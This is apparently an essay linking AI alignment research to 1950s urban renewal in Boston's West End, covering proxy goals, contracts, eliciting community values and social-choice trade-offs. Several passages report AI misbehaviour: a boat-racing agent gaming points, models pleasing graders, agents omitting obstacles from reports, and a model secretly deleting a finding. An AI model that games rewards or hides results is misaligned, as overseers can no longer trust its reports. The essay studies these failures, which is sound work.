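Even when the conditions hold, the theorem describes only the eventual result of optimisation, not how soon the harm begins. A partial measure may be useful for years. The theorem also treats the public as a single person with a single set of values, so it cannot be used to weigh what the people who moved into the West End's towers gained against what the old residents lost.

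### Two remedies and their limits

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change anything the proxy omits. Its gains are then real, because nothing else has been lost. But in the two-good city, this rule would block any improvement in housing, since the city is already using all 100 units. It would help only if there were spare resources, or if the proxy included several goods that the agent could trade against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep an agent from changing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

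Their other remedy is for a person to check at regular intervals how the world has changed, then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This does not work if the robot would destroy a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted goods only what it can use for the counted ones.

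The person should then include in the proxy the attributes that would currently benefit most from extra resources. At the start, one more unit is worth twice as much in housing as in ties, so counting only housing is sensible. At 50 the two are equal, and the person should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of small steps like this always improves matters, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

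How far the agent moves between reviews matters a great deal. A council that reviews the programme after every 10 units will stop it at 50, with a true value of 14.1. If the agent moves 70 units between reviews, the first review comes at 90, when residents are already worse off than before. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each review, the person picks the attributes that would benefit most and least from another unit, lets the agent trade only between those two, and holds everything else constant.

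Mistakes are harder to correct in a real city than in the model. The council has to find out what residents now value most, which the old measure does not show. It also cannot restore a community by rebuilding its houses, whereas the robot in the model can move resources back. The stages in Boston's relocation plan could have given the council chances to review the project, but the redevelopment authority took the whole West End at once, so a council that changed its mind after the first stage would have had much less left to save.

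### How human agents fill the gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an ideal complete contract, which would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but which nobody can write. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

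Contracts are incomplete for several reasons. The parties may overlook something, or decide that working out and writing down more terms would cost too much. A court may be unable to check whether someone has met a term. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate later or to let a judge with better information decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers of AI rewards face much the same difficulties, and that mistakes in those rewards are therefore routine and largely unavoidable. In one case, an AI system rewarded with points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

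An example from earlier AI safety research shows how people cope with incomplete instructions. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for carrying boxes. A human mover with an equally brief contract walks around the vase. Courts might make the mover pay for breaking it, customers might stop hiring someone so careless, and the mover would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom add an implied term about vases to the contract.

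Adding a rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes held medical equipment for injured people, most people would want the mover to hurry and ignore the vase, but they might not if the vase were sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must be able to work out what a particular community would condemn, which is different from learning one person's preferences.

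Law and custom filled some gaps in urban renewal, as when some southern courts limited the land that agencies could seize. But Boston's officials also had laws, reputations and consciences, and they still demolished homes that met their own standard. This may be partly because they followed other planners' customs, and few planners would have condemned a colleague for clearing a street of shops and homes that its residents loved. An AI system that learned what is acceptable from planning documents could easily pick up the same attitude.

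Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite work in contract theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when only some of an agent's tasks can be measured, strongly rewarding those can draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. The city could likewise stop rewarding improvements in housing quality above 50. Once quality reached 50, an agent would have no reason to sacrifice more ties, but the city would need some idea of where to set the cap.

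*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that human agents have desires of their own, and attributes misalignment in AI entirely to the system's lack of information about what its principal wants. This difference seems to favour AI planners, which would not care about their careers or a mayor's re-election. However, it applies to an agent whose reward someone programs directly. Companies now train language models partly on graders' judgements, and a model may learn to please the grader rather than do what its principal wants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this has happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes it as solving extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one critic's opinion, based partly on other users' reactions.

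### Do today's AI agents ask what a vague instruction means?

Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people expect of one another, so one that controlled the robot would probably know to go around the vase. The mayor's request for "a livelier downtown" is harder because custom does not settle what it means. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague questions into three kinds: asking for clarification, stating an assumption and going ahead, and answering as though nothing were missing. The first two are reasonable, since an official can correct a stated assumption. The third is the most dangerous in planning, because the official may not realise that the agent has made a choice.

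Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions in a standard test, more than the other methods compared, but still answered about one in seven without asking. Across both vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether a question was needed in about 84% of cases. This accuracy matters because an agent could catch every vague instruction by questioning everything.

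Agents also ask poor questions. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks, let agents question a simulated user, and had another language model judge their questions. In trials where the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification 38% of the time, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Across all the models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26% of trials, but in 48% of trials where both the questions and the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, though harder tasks could have led to both the poor questions and the failures.

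In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that AI agents' performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, because some answers were irrelevant or unusable. The researchers trained a model to ask only about things that mattered to the task and that the user was likely to know. It did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. This approach would be valuable to a city, since residents have limited time and may not know, for instance, how much a repair would cost.

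The software around a model also affects the results. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested combinations of models and "harnesses", the programs that supply a model with information and let it use tools. The same change of harness could make one model succeed more often and another fail more often. A good result for a model in one product is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave in a housing department's system.

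Nearly all of this evidence is about tasks where someone already has an answer in mind and the agent only needs to find it out. A vague public goal may have no such answer. If an AI agent had asked Congress in 1949 which homes were not decent, it might have restarted the argument that the vague wording had avoided. That could have been better than leaving the question to a local agency, but better questions alone would not have produced an agreement. The agent would also have been asking Congress or an official rather than the people who lived in the West End.

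### Staying in scope and reporting obstacles

AI companies also test whether their agents exceed their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for more serious misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on a later test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

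These habits are useful, but an agent that stays within its authority can still do harm if that authority is too broad. Boston's redevelopment authority had the legal power to clear the West End. An AI agent with the same instructions could have asked for and received permission at each step and still produced the same empty site.

Officials can revise a goal only if the agent tells them what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions, so the problem seems at least partly fixable. A city that bought the model without those instructions might not benefit.

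An omission like this could be serious in a relocation programme. Suppose an agent has to check the new homes of 500 displaced families and cannot find records for 200 of them. If it reports that 95% of the homes it checked were sound but doesn't mention the 200 missing records, the council may think the programme is going well. Boston's relocation records had a similar gap.

Some agents have withheld information for reasons many people would sympathise with. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told AI models that they had made a discovery and had to report it to an organisation whose reports often leaked to the military. Some of the discoveries were dangerous, though the instructions did not say so. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of trials it also deleted the result without saying so. GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models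 rarely deleted the finding, and always disclosed the deletion when they did.

The scenario was artificial and much more extreme than city planning, but it shows that an agent can settle a question its instructions leave open without telling anyone. For example, a planning agent might leave figures on race out of a report because it judged them too sensitive, and so hide the kind of discrimination that the Commission on Civil Rights investigated.

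### Would an AI system do better than a 1950s planner?

The old scores were narrow partly because collecting the facts and adding up the points took a lot of work. A language model can read thousands of letters in which tenants describe a sister upstairs or a grocer who gives them credit. If a model had read the West End's relocation files in time, it could have identified the households that depended on the hospital next door. The authority could then have looked for homes nearby before moving those households.

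AI systems also work much faster. A quick decision to repair the West End could have spared its residents years of uncertainty, but speed becomes dangerous when an agent's choices take effect before anyone can review them. Boston's school timetable did little lasting damage because the district withdrew it before it took effect. Demolition crews have sped up less than planning software, so a city could still require a long pause between the plan and the first demolition.

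One AI system may also serve many cities. In the 1950s, cities used different scores, so their mistakes differed. English councils are now starting to share one planning assistant. If a shared system undervalued corner shops, it could do so in every city that used it, and no council would have an independent method to compare it with. But the system's developer could also correct the fault everywhere, and officials could find it sooner by comparing results across cities. Uniform mistakes are not entirely new, since every city in the renewal programme faced the same federal subsidy for clearance.

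Systems able to read anything partly solve the problem of legibility, because an agency can now consider things that would never have fitted on an inspector's form. It therefore has less need to reduce a neighbourhood to a few numbers.

But the system can read only what people have written down or are willing to say. Some of the practical knowledge that James Scott described is hard to put into words, and residents may have good reasons to hide the rest. A West End landlord who let a tenant work as a janitor instead of paying rent might not have wanted the city to know. A language model also has no more information than a clerk had about people who do not write to the council.

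The system may also read about something and still give it too little weight. Suppose the city's system learns from residents' letters that ties matter, but counts them at half their true worth. It then maximises √q + ½√t by putting 80 units into housing and 20 into ties. The true value is 13.4, the same as before the programme began. If the system counts ties at a quarter of their worth, it puts about 94 units into housing and the true value falls to 12.1. Both results are better than the 10 that residents get when the measure ignores ties, so reading the letters helps, but a strong optimiser can still eliminate all the programme's benefit if the weights are wrong.

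A council choosing among 40 districts still cannot read every letter, so the system has to summarise or rank the districts, which discards detail again. A resident with a copy of Portland's blight analysis could at least have checked the arithmetic. A language model that reads 3,000 letters makes a district easier for the city to understand, but if it describes the district's community ties as "moderate", a resident who disagrees has no calculation to check.

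## How can an AI system find out what a community values?

A planning system that gives neighbourhood ties half their true weight can undo all the good it does, so it needs to learn what residents value and how much. Elicitation means finding this out, whether through surveys, meetings or questions from an AI system. Researchers have tried several approaches, mostly in experiments from before 2025 that did not involve people's homes. Recent studies of Montreal's streets and a consultation in Kentucky are closer to real planning.

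### Treating the stated goal as a clue

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described a robot that helps a person while learning what the person wants from what they do. A year later, in *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied a similar idea to written goals. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of their wishes in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. In one example, designers train a robot on grass and dirt and never think to mention lava. If the robot later encounters lava, it may walk across it if it follows the reward literally, but if it treats the reward as evidence, it has no reason to think lava is safe and goes around.

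A planning system could treat a blight score the same way. The reformers assumed that homes without toilets usually had other faults too. If a district has old plumbing but sound buildings and sociable neighbors, a high score is weaker evidence that anyone would want the district demolished.

Suppose a system has to recommend either clearing or repairing such a district. It estimates a 90% chance that the council mainly wants modern buildings and a 10% chance that it mainly wants the present residents to be better off. Asking the council causes a delay that reduces the value of the outcome by 1 unit, but the system then picks the better plan. These numbers are invented.

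| | Council wants modern buildings | Council wants residents better off | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | −30 | 6.0 |
| Repair | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |

Asking is the best choice even though the system is fairly sure of the answer. If it were more than about 97% sure, it would clear without asking. At 99%, for example, clearing would be worth 9.6 and asking only 8.9. An overconfident system would therefore behave much like one that had no doubts.

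The system's list of possible goals also has to include the right one. If its designers left out the residents' welfare, no evidence could raise the probability of that goal above zero. The council's answer would reveal only what the council wants, so the system also has to ask residents.

### Learning from choices

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to put a number on what they care about. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, used such choices to design a rule for a charity that delivers surplus food. The charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients had different views about who should get each delivery. A short drive saves a volunteer's time, for instance, but the poorest neighbourhood may be further away. The method had four steps:

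1. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in things such as driving distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation.
2. Software estimated from these choices how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own rules.
3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients.
4. The Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it, combined the rankings into one list.

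Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, thinks this kind of involvement makes people more willing to accept the resulting system. Involving people this way also shows how much weight they give to different things, which most surveys do not. If a tenant keeps choosing a flat without a bath on her sister's street over one with a bath across the city, she is giving more weight to living near her sister than to having a bath.

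But the software can learn only about the factors its designers include in the pairs. If every option lists only plumbing, floor space and rent, the software will estimate how much residents value those, but not how much they value living near their sisters.

An AI system that learns from people's past choices can also preserve old prejudices. Das gives the example of a committee in 1960s Seattle that decided which patients would get dialysis. The committee relied heavily on ideas of social worth that favoured people with more money. A model trained on its decisions would have favoured them too.

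Later researchers have built on the method. In the participatory budgeting scheme *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), residents vote on some of the weights in the allocation rule before it runs. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that people contribute whole models, whose rankings a system could combine as WeBuildAI did. Its researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, so they have not yet tested whether contributors could govern such a system together.

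### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The two organisations called the method Collective Constitutional AI, because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an open-source website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own.

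The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and reworded them as principles. About half of these principles overlapped with the company's own. The researchers then trained one model on each list. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test.

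The experiment showed that a company could use public votes to train a working model. OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when it surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed parts of its published rules.

Written rules would be useful in planning because residents can read them and object. A rule such as "keep families near their relatives" would have covered something that Boston's penalty points left out. But it would not have specified how many missing bathrooms should outweigh being near relatives. When two popular rules conflict, the system needs some other way to decide how much weight to give each.

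### Drafting statements that people can share

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, helps small groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported on it in 2024, after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best predicted support and revised it after members criticised it.

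Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. That is a modest lead, and the mediators were participants without professional training. The more successful statements also included some of the dissenters' points.

A shared statement could still leave out what matters most to a few people. Almost everyone in the West End, and the officials who demolished it, could have endorsed "a clean, safe neighbourhood with good homes".

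Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces several statements so that different groups can each have their own. If 100 people get five statements, each statement represents 20 of them. The method aims to ensure that no 20 people would all much prefer some other statement to the ones they were given. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. A 2025 extension by Niclas Boehmer and colleagues allowed for errors by the language model and applied the method to suggestions for improving a city.

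### Asking for the values behind opinions

Whether two people want the same thing doesn't show whether they have the same reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes an attempt to find those reasons. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice well, and wrote each person's answer on a "values card" for them to approve.

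Participants then read short stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. Their answers formed a "moral graph", in which arrows led from each value to one that people thought wiser in a given situation. About 89% of participants said the process represented them well. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not been judged the wisest.

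Questions like these might have shown why people in Akron approved of renewal and what they still feared losing. But a planner cannot tell from a value such as "being there for family" which homes to keep. The stories also need to be written carefully, because the way a model tells one could influence which value seems wiser. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others, 2025) has since argued that both institutions and AI systems should work from fuller descriptions of what people value.

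### What an average hid in Montreal

Rashid Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, has spent several years asking Montreal residents to judge the city's streets. For *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and Koseki worked with 35 people, including wheelchair users, older people, immigrants and LGBTQ residents, and interviewed 28 of them. Twelve people rated photographs of 20 streets from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and 17 ranked a smaller set.

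Some LGBTQ participants gave Rue de la Commune a 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it a 1. Wheelchair users also gave Place d'Armes a 1 because of its kerbs, although others rated it higher. Many LGBTQ participants liked lively streets with symbols of welcome, such as flags, but older people tended to rate these streets lower because of noise and crowding.

If half the people surveyed rate a street 4 and half rate it 1, the average is 2.5, which describes nobody's experience. A more representative sample could hide the problem even more. If one resident in 50 uses a wheelchair and rates the street 1, and everyone else rates it 4, the average is 3.94 and the street looks almost perfect.

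The groups in the published comparison had only two people each, so their scores are weak evidence of what all older or LGBTQ Montrealers think. The wheelchair users' complaint needs less statistical support, because one person who cannot get over a kerb is enough to show that it is a barrier.

Some disagreements were mistakes, such as not noticing a ramp, and group discussion could clear these up, but others remained. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) found that people agreed more about how attractive a street was than about how inclusive it was. In the ranking exercise, agreement about which streets were inclusive or practical was close to zero or negative. Older men, young women and people with impaired mobility gave lower typical ratings for inclusivity than other groups.

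Mushkani then trained a model to predict an overall score and the separate ratings of six groups, and applied it to about 45,000 street photographs. The separate scores improve on an average because a planner can see that a street works badly for wheelchair users even if most people like it. On places the model had not seen in training, its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the ratings.

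That figure rests on little data, because the participants had rated only 60 spots and the final test used about nine of them. *Street Review* (2025), an earlier account of the project, reports that only two participants had impaired mobility. A citywide map of how people with impaired mobility would rate the streets therefore extends the judgement of two people to tens of thousands of photographs.

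Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, points out that the photographs do not reliably show harassment, policing or whether people feel they belong. Mushkani wants cities to use the maps to decide where to look more closely, and to keep the groups' scores separate when the groups disagree.

A related project used residents' choices to train a system that generates pictures of imaginary public spaces. In a later workshop, 25 residents made 2,100 comparisons between its pictures and those of the original system. They preferred the new pictures 700 times and the old ones 300 times, and chose neither 1,100 times. A developer who left out the neutral answers could report that residents preferred the new system 70% of the time, but they preferred it in only a third of all comparisons. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as evidence that residents often had too little in the pictures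 to judge by, or that their values conflicted.

### A county consultation in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects around 233,000 by 2050. In 2025 it used a website to ask the public what they would like to see there over the next 25 years. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the county built the site with a local consultancy, Google's Jigsaw unit and the non-profit behind Polis. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could post ideas and vote on other people's.

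The project's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, records 1,034,868 votes from 7,890 residents in 33 days. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, said a town hall meeting on the same topics would draw 23 people, according to Gizmodo. The turnout was about one in 20 county residents. Organisers have compared it to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but the whole county could take part.

Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool that uses Google's Gemini models, sorted the 3,940 ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics, measured how much people agreed on each, and wrote a report. Google Cloud says this saved an average of 28 days of work. More than half of the ideas had support from at least 80% of the people who voted on them. Popular ideas included better access to medical specialists, protection for historic buildings and reuse of empty commercial space.

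The average participant voted about 131 times, covering roughly 3% of the ideas. Each idea therefore typically received votes from only a few hundred people, all of whom had chosen to take part, and an approval rate of 80% means 80% of that group. Participants also didn't have to choose between ideas, so a resident could support a sports complex, a new rail link and lower taxes even if the county could afford only one of them.

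The county government acted on some of the results. Redevelopment of the riverfront had over 80% support, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, and Apolitical says the county used this when it asked the federal government for money. Eight groups of local volunteers then combined the public's ideas with their own. The resulting plan, BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), has nine priorities and went to the county's governing body in April 2026. Planners have also begun sorting the public's ideas under the headings of the county's next comprehensive plan and marking those that divided residents.

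The strategic plan includes the riverfront, a larger convention centre and a shared story for promoting the region. It does not link each priority to the votes, so residents cannot easily tell which ones would have been included without them.

Some of the priorities are also as vague as the 1949 goal of a decent home, such as weaving "wellness into every area of our lives so all our residents thrive". BG 2050 Initiative proposes five-year cycles of measurable activity, so somebody will have to choose what to measure. The county knows much more about what people like after a million votes, but it has not decided what would count as success.

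### Would these methods have revealed the West End's losses?

The table gives a rough judgement of what each method would have added in Boston if the city had used it well before the demolition.

| Method | What it might have revealed | What it could easily have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the goal | That clearance was risky enough to ask about first | Residents' values, if it asked only officials |
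| Learning from choices | How much space or comfort people would give up for low rent or nearby relatives | Anything missing from the choices |
| Rules written by the public | Wide support for low rents and keeping families together | How to settle conflicts between popular rules |
| AI-drafted statements | A shared case for repair, and the views of sizeable minorities | Needs that few households had |
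| Interviews about values | Why familiar streets and faces mattered | How many homes and families were affected |

Combining these methods would have worked better than using any one alone. In open interviews, residents could have mentioned credit at the grocer's or visits to the hospital, and planners could then have included these in the choices they offered other residents.

Small groups would still have needed special attention. Of the 2,555 households relocated, an estimated 75 to 100 had someone in weekly hospital care. Under generative social choice, a group that small would be sure of consideration only if the city allowed at least 26 to 35 statements, depending on the group's size. With five statements, it could be left out. A count of the hospital's outpatients would have found these families more reliably than any measure of opinion.

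Boston also had time to ask residents what they valued, since five years passed between announcing the project and taking the land. Ten full-time interviewers could have spent an hour with each of the 2,555 households in less than seven weeks, not counting travel and repeat visits. AI interviewers would reduce the cost, but the city could have afforded human ones. Lindemann's team did much of this work while the officials went ahead with the project.

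Even a good interviewer might have missed some losses. Some people who had not said they liked the West End grieved severely after it was gone. They may not have known how much they relied on the place, since people seldom think about a neighbour's help until they have to manage without it. Questions about daily life could reveal some of this reliance, because a tenant who has never thought of community as a value can still say who minded the children last week. A city could also ask people displaced by earlier projects what they wished they had known.

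### Who is missing, and who frames the questions

Online consultation avoids some of the problems of meetings that few people can attend, but it also misses some residents. Bowling Green's organisers translated the voting pages into the nine languages most used in local emergency calls, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*. The calls were a sensible guide to which languages people needed, but translation could not help residents who never heard of the website or did not trust it with their views.

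A follow-up called We the People instead involved about 2,500 Americans chosen at random from every congressional district, PBS reported. A random sample gives a better picture of the country than an open invitation does. For a clearance project, though, a city would need to hear from nearly every household it planned to move, because a sample could easily miss the one that depended on a particular doctor. It would also have to start early, because people are much harder to find once they have moved away, as many West Enders had before the city took the land.

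People who want to hide an informal arrangement from officials would probably tell more to an interviewer from outside the agency who promised not to pass on names than to a city chatbot.

Organisers can also influence the answers before anyone votes. In Bowling Green, the groups of local leaders supplied the opening statements, and volunteer moderators checked new ones, mainly for repetition and personal information. This is a reasonable way to start, and residents added thousands of ideas. But residents were asked what they would like to see in the future, which encourages people to mention new things they want more than old things they worry about losing.

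If Boston had asked West Enders whether they wanted modern homes by the river, most of them could have honestly said yes. They would have answered differently if told that the homes would be luxury flats they could not afford. Any system that collects opinions about a plan therefore needs to explain which residents would have to move and what they would pay.

### Can simulated residents stand in for real ones?

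A city short on time might ask a language model what residents would say. The best results so far come from simulations based on real people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents predicted their subjects' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

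Models do less well without the interviews. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) compared seven general AI models with 12 Montrealers who had described 100 street scenes. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.31. Most did better on visible features than on judgements such as whether a place felt welcoming.

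These were 2025 models, and current ones may do better. Part of the gap came from disagreement among the people themselves, and some scenes had only one human description to compare with. Mushkani found that the models tended to do worst where people agreed least. Planners most need to hear from residents on those questions, because one person's answer is a poor guide to another's.

A city that has already interviewed residents could try out follow-up questions on simulated residents, then take any surprising answers back to the real ones.

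## Who should settle the trade-offs, and who can stop the system?

Suppose a city knows exactly what every household wants, and how much. It is considering a clearance project that would benefit 1,000 households by 10 units each and harm 100 households by 60 units each. To decide whether to go ahead, the city still needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements or interests into one decision.

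### The same facts, different decisions

On a plain sum, clearance wins. The gains come to 10,000 units and the losses to 6,000. But the city might count a unit lost more heavily than a unit gained, perhaps because the losers are poorer or because the project is forced on them. If w is the weight on each unit lost, then:

weighted total = 10,000 − 6,000 × w

| Weight on losses (w) | Weighted total | Decision |
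|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | Clear |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | Clear |
| 1.67 | about 0 | Break-even |
| 2 | −2,000 | Don't clear |
| 3 | −8,000 | Don't clear |

Other rules don't use the weight. A majority vote would approve the project by 1,000 households to 100, but a rule that no household may lose more than 50 units would reject it.

If the units are dollars, one reason for a higher weight is that a dollar usually matters more to a poor family than to a rich one. Say the losers have half the winners' income. If the value of money rises with the square root of income, a dollar is worth about 1.4 times as much to the losers, and the project passes. If it rises with the logarithm, a dollar is worth twice as much, and the project fails. Both formulas are plausible. Research on how people treat risks to their own income gives some guidance, but it doesn't establish how much one family's loss should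 count against another's gain.

### If the winners could pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that seems to avoid this problem. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The clearance project passes easily, because each winner could give up 6 units, enough to pay every loser 60, and still keep 4.

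The test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. He thought economists had no special authority on whether to compensate the landowners, because that was a political question. Leaving compensation undecided may be tolerable when the losers are landowners, but in the West End they were mostly tenants.

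If the winners do pay, nobody loses and the project passes at any weight, so there is no need to argue about weights. If they don't, 100 households are each 60 units worse off, and the disagreement about weights remains. *Harming Irreparably* makes a similar complaint about economists who supported financial liberalisation, arguing that they knew it would harm some people, often the most vulnerable, and that the compensation test was a main part of the policy's defence.

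The test also has a logical flaw. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one situation to another can pass the test, and so can the move back. Feldman notes that adding up gains and losses in money is consistent if relative prices stay the same. Clearance changed relative prices by making cheap housing scarcer and raising its price.

Money is a poor measure of some losses. In the earlier hypothetical city, a poor household had $2,008 a year left after rent, so it could not have offered $3,000 to save its home, however much it loved the place. If asked instead what it would accept to leave, the household would name a much higher figure, and for some families no sum would be enough.

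### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine people's rankings of the options into one consistent ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet:

1. It works for any coherent set of individual preferences.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too.
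3. No one person's preferences always decide the result.
4. The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four once there are three or more options. Majority voting shows how things go wrong. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the plans for a district like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
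| Tenants | Repair | Leave alone | Clear |
| Shopkeepers | Leave alone | Clear | Repair |
| Commuters | Clear | Repair | Leave alone |

Two of the three groups prefer clearing the district to repairing it, two prefer repairing it to leaving it alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to clearing it, so each plan loses to another. If the city first votes between clearing and repairing, and then between the winner and leaving the district alone, the district is left alone. If it first votes between repairing and leaving the district alone, and then between the winner and clearing, the district is cleared. An AI system that only arranged the order of the votes could therefore decide the outcome.

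Many real disputes don't produce a circle like this one, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that voting is pointless or that every public decision is arbitrary. Majority rule meets all four conditions when there are only two options, so the theorem doesn't apply to the choice of whether to clear in the first example. The difficulty there is deciding how much the losses should count.

Arrow's theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, and a ranking can't show that each loser loses six times what each winner gains. Blackorby and Bossert argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004) that the most promising way around the theorem is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen thought such comparisons could be justified, while Arrow held that they had no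 meaning. AI interviews might supply some of the richer information, but somebody would still have to put two families' losses on one scale, which amounts to choosing the weight.

### Who might choose the weights

An elected council has the best general claim to settle the trade-offs, because voters can remove it and it has to answer to the whole city. In the example, however, the winners outnumber the losers by ten to one, so a council that wants to be re-elected has little reason to set the weight above 1.67.

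Judges don't need the votes of the people who benefit, so they are better placed to protect a small group. But they see one case at a time, and legal training doesn't prepare them to weigh tax revenue against a corner shop. They are more useful for enforcing a limit that legislators have already written.

Experts are the right people to estimate the 10 and the 60. A doctor knows what damp does to a child's lungs, and a planner knows what a new road costs. Neither has special knowledge of how much a displaced family's loss should count. Estimates and value judgements are easy to confuse, though, once they are combined in one score.

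Randomly chosen citizens have no election to win and can spend weeks on the evidence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's abortion law before the 2018 referendum. But a random panel may not include anyone who would lose from a project. If a project would displace 100 of a city's 100,000 households, a panel of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including someone from those households.

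Those households know the most about their own losses and have the most at stake. But if each had a veto, the last one to agree could demand nearly everything the winners stood to gain. The households would also have little reason to consider people who hoped to move in.

The AI developer may end up settling the trade-offs by default, because software needs some setting to run. Developers know best how their system reacts when a weight changes, but residents can't vote a company out. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports that civil servants in Amsterdam said the people who build public AI systems lack accountability to citizens, especially when they work for an outside company.

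A city can divide the work. Experts could estimate the gains and losses, and the council could choose the weight in public after hearing from a citizens' panel. The law could guarantee affected households some rights whatever weight the council chose, and the AI's developer could leave the setting blank until the council fills it in. Residents would then know who had made the choice, though it could still be wrong.

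### Courts, relocation payments and a freeway revolt

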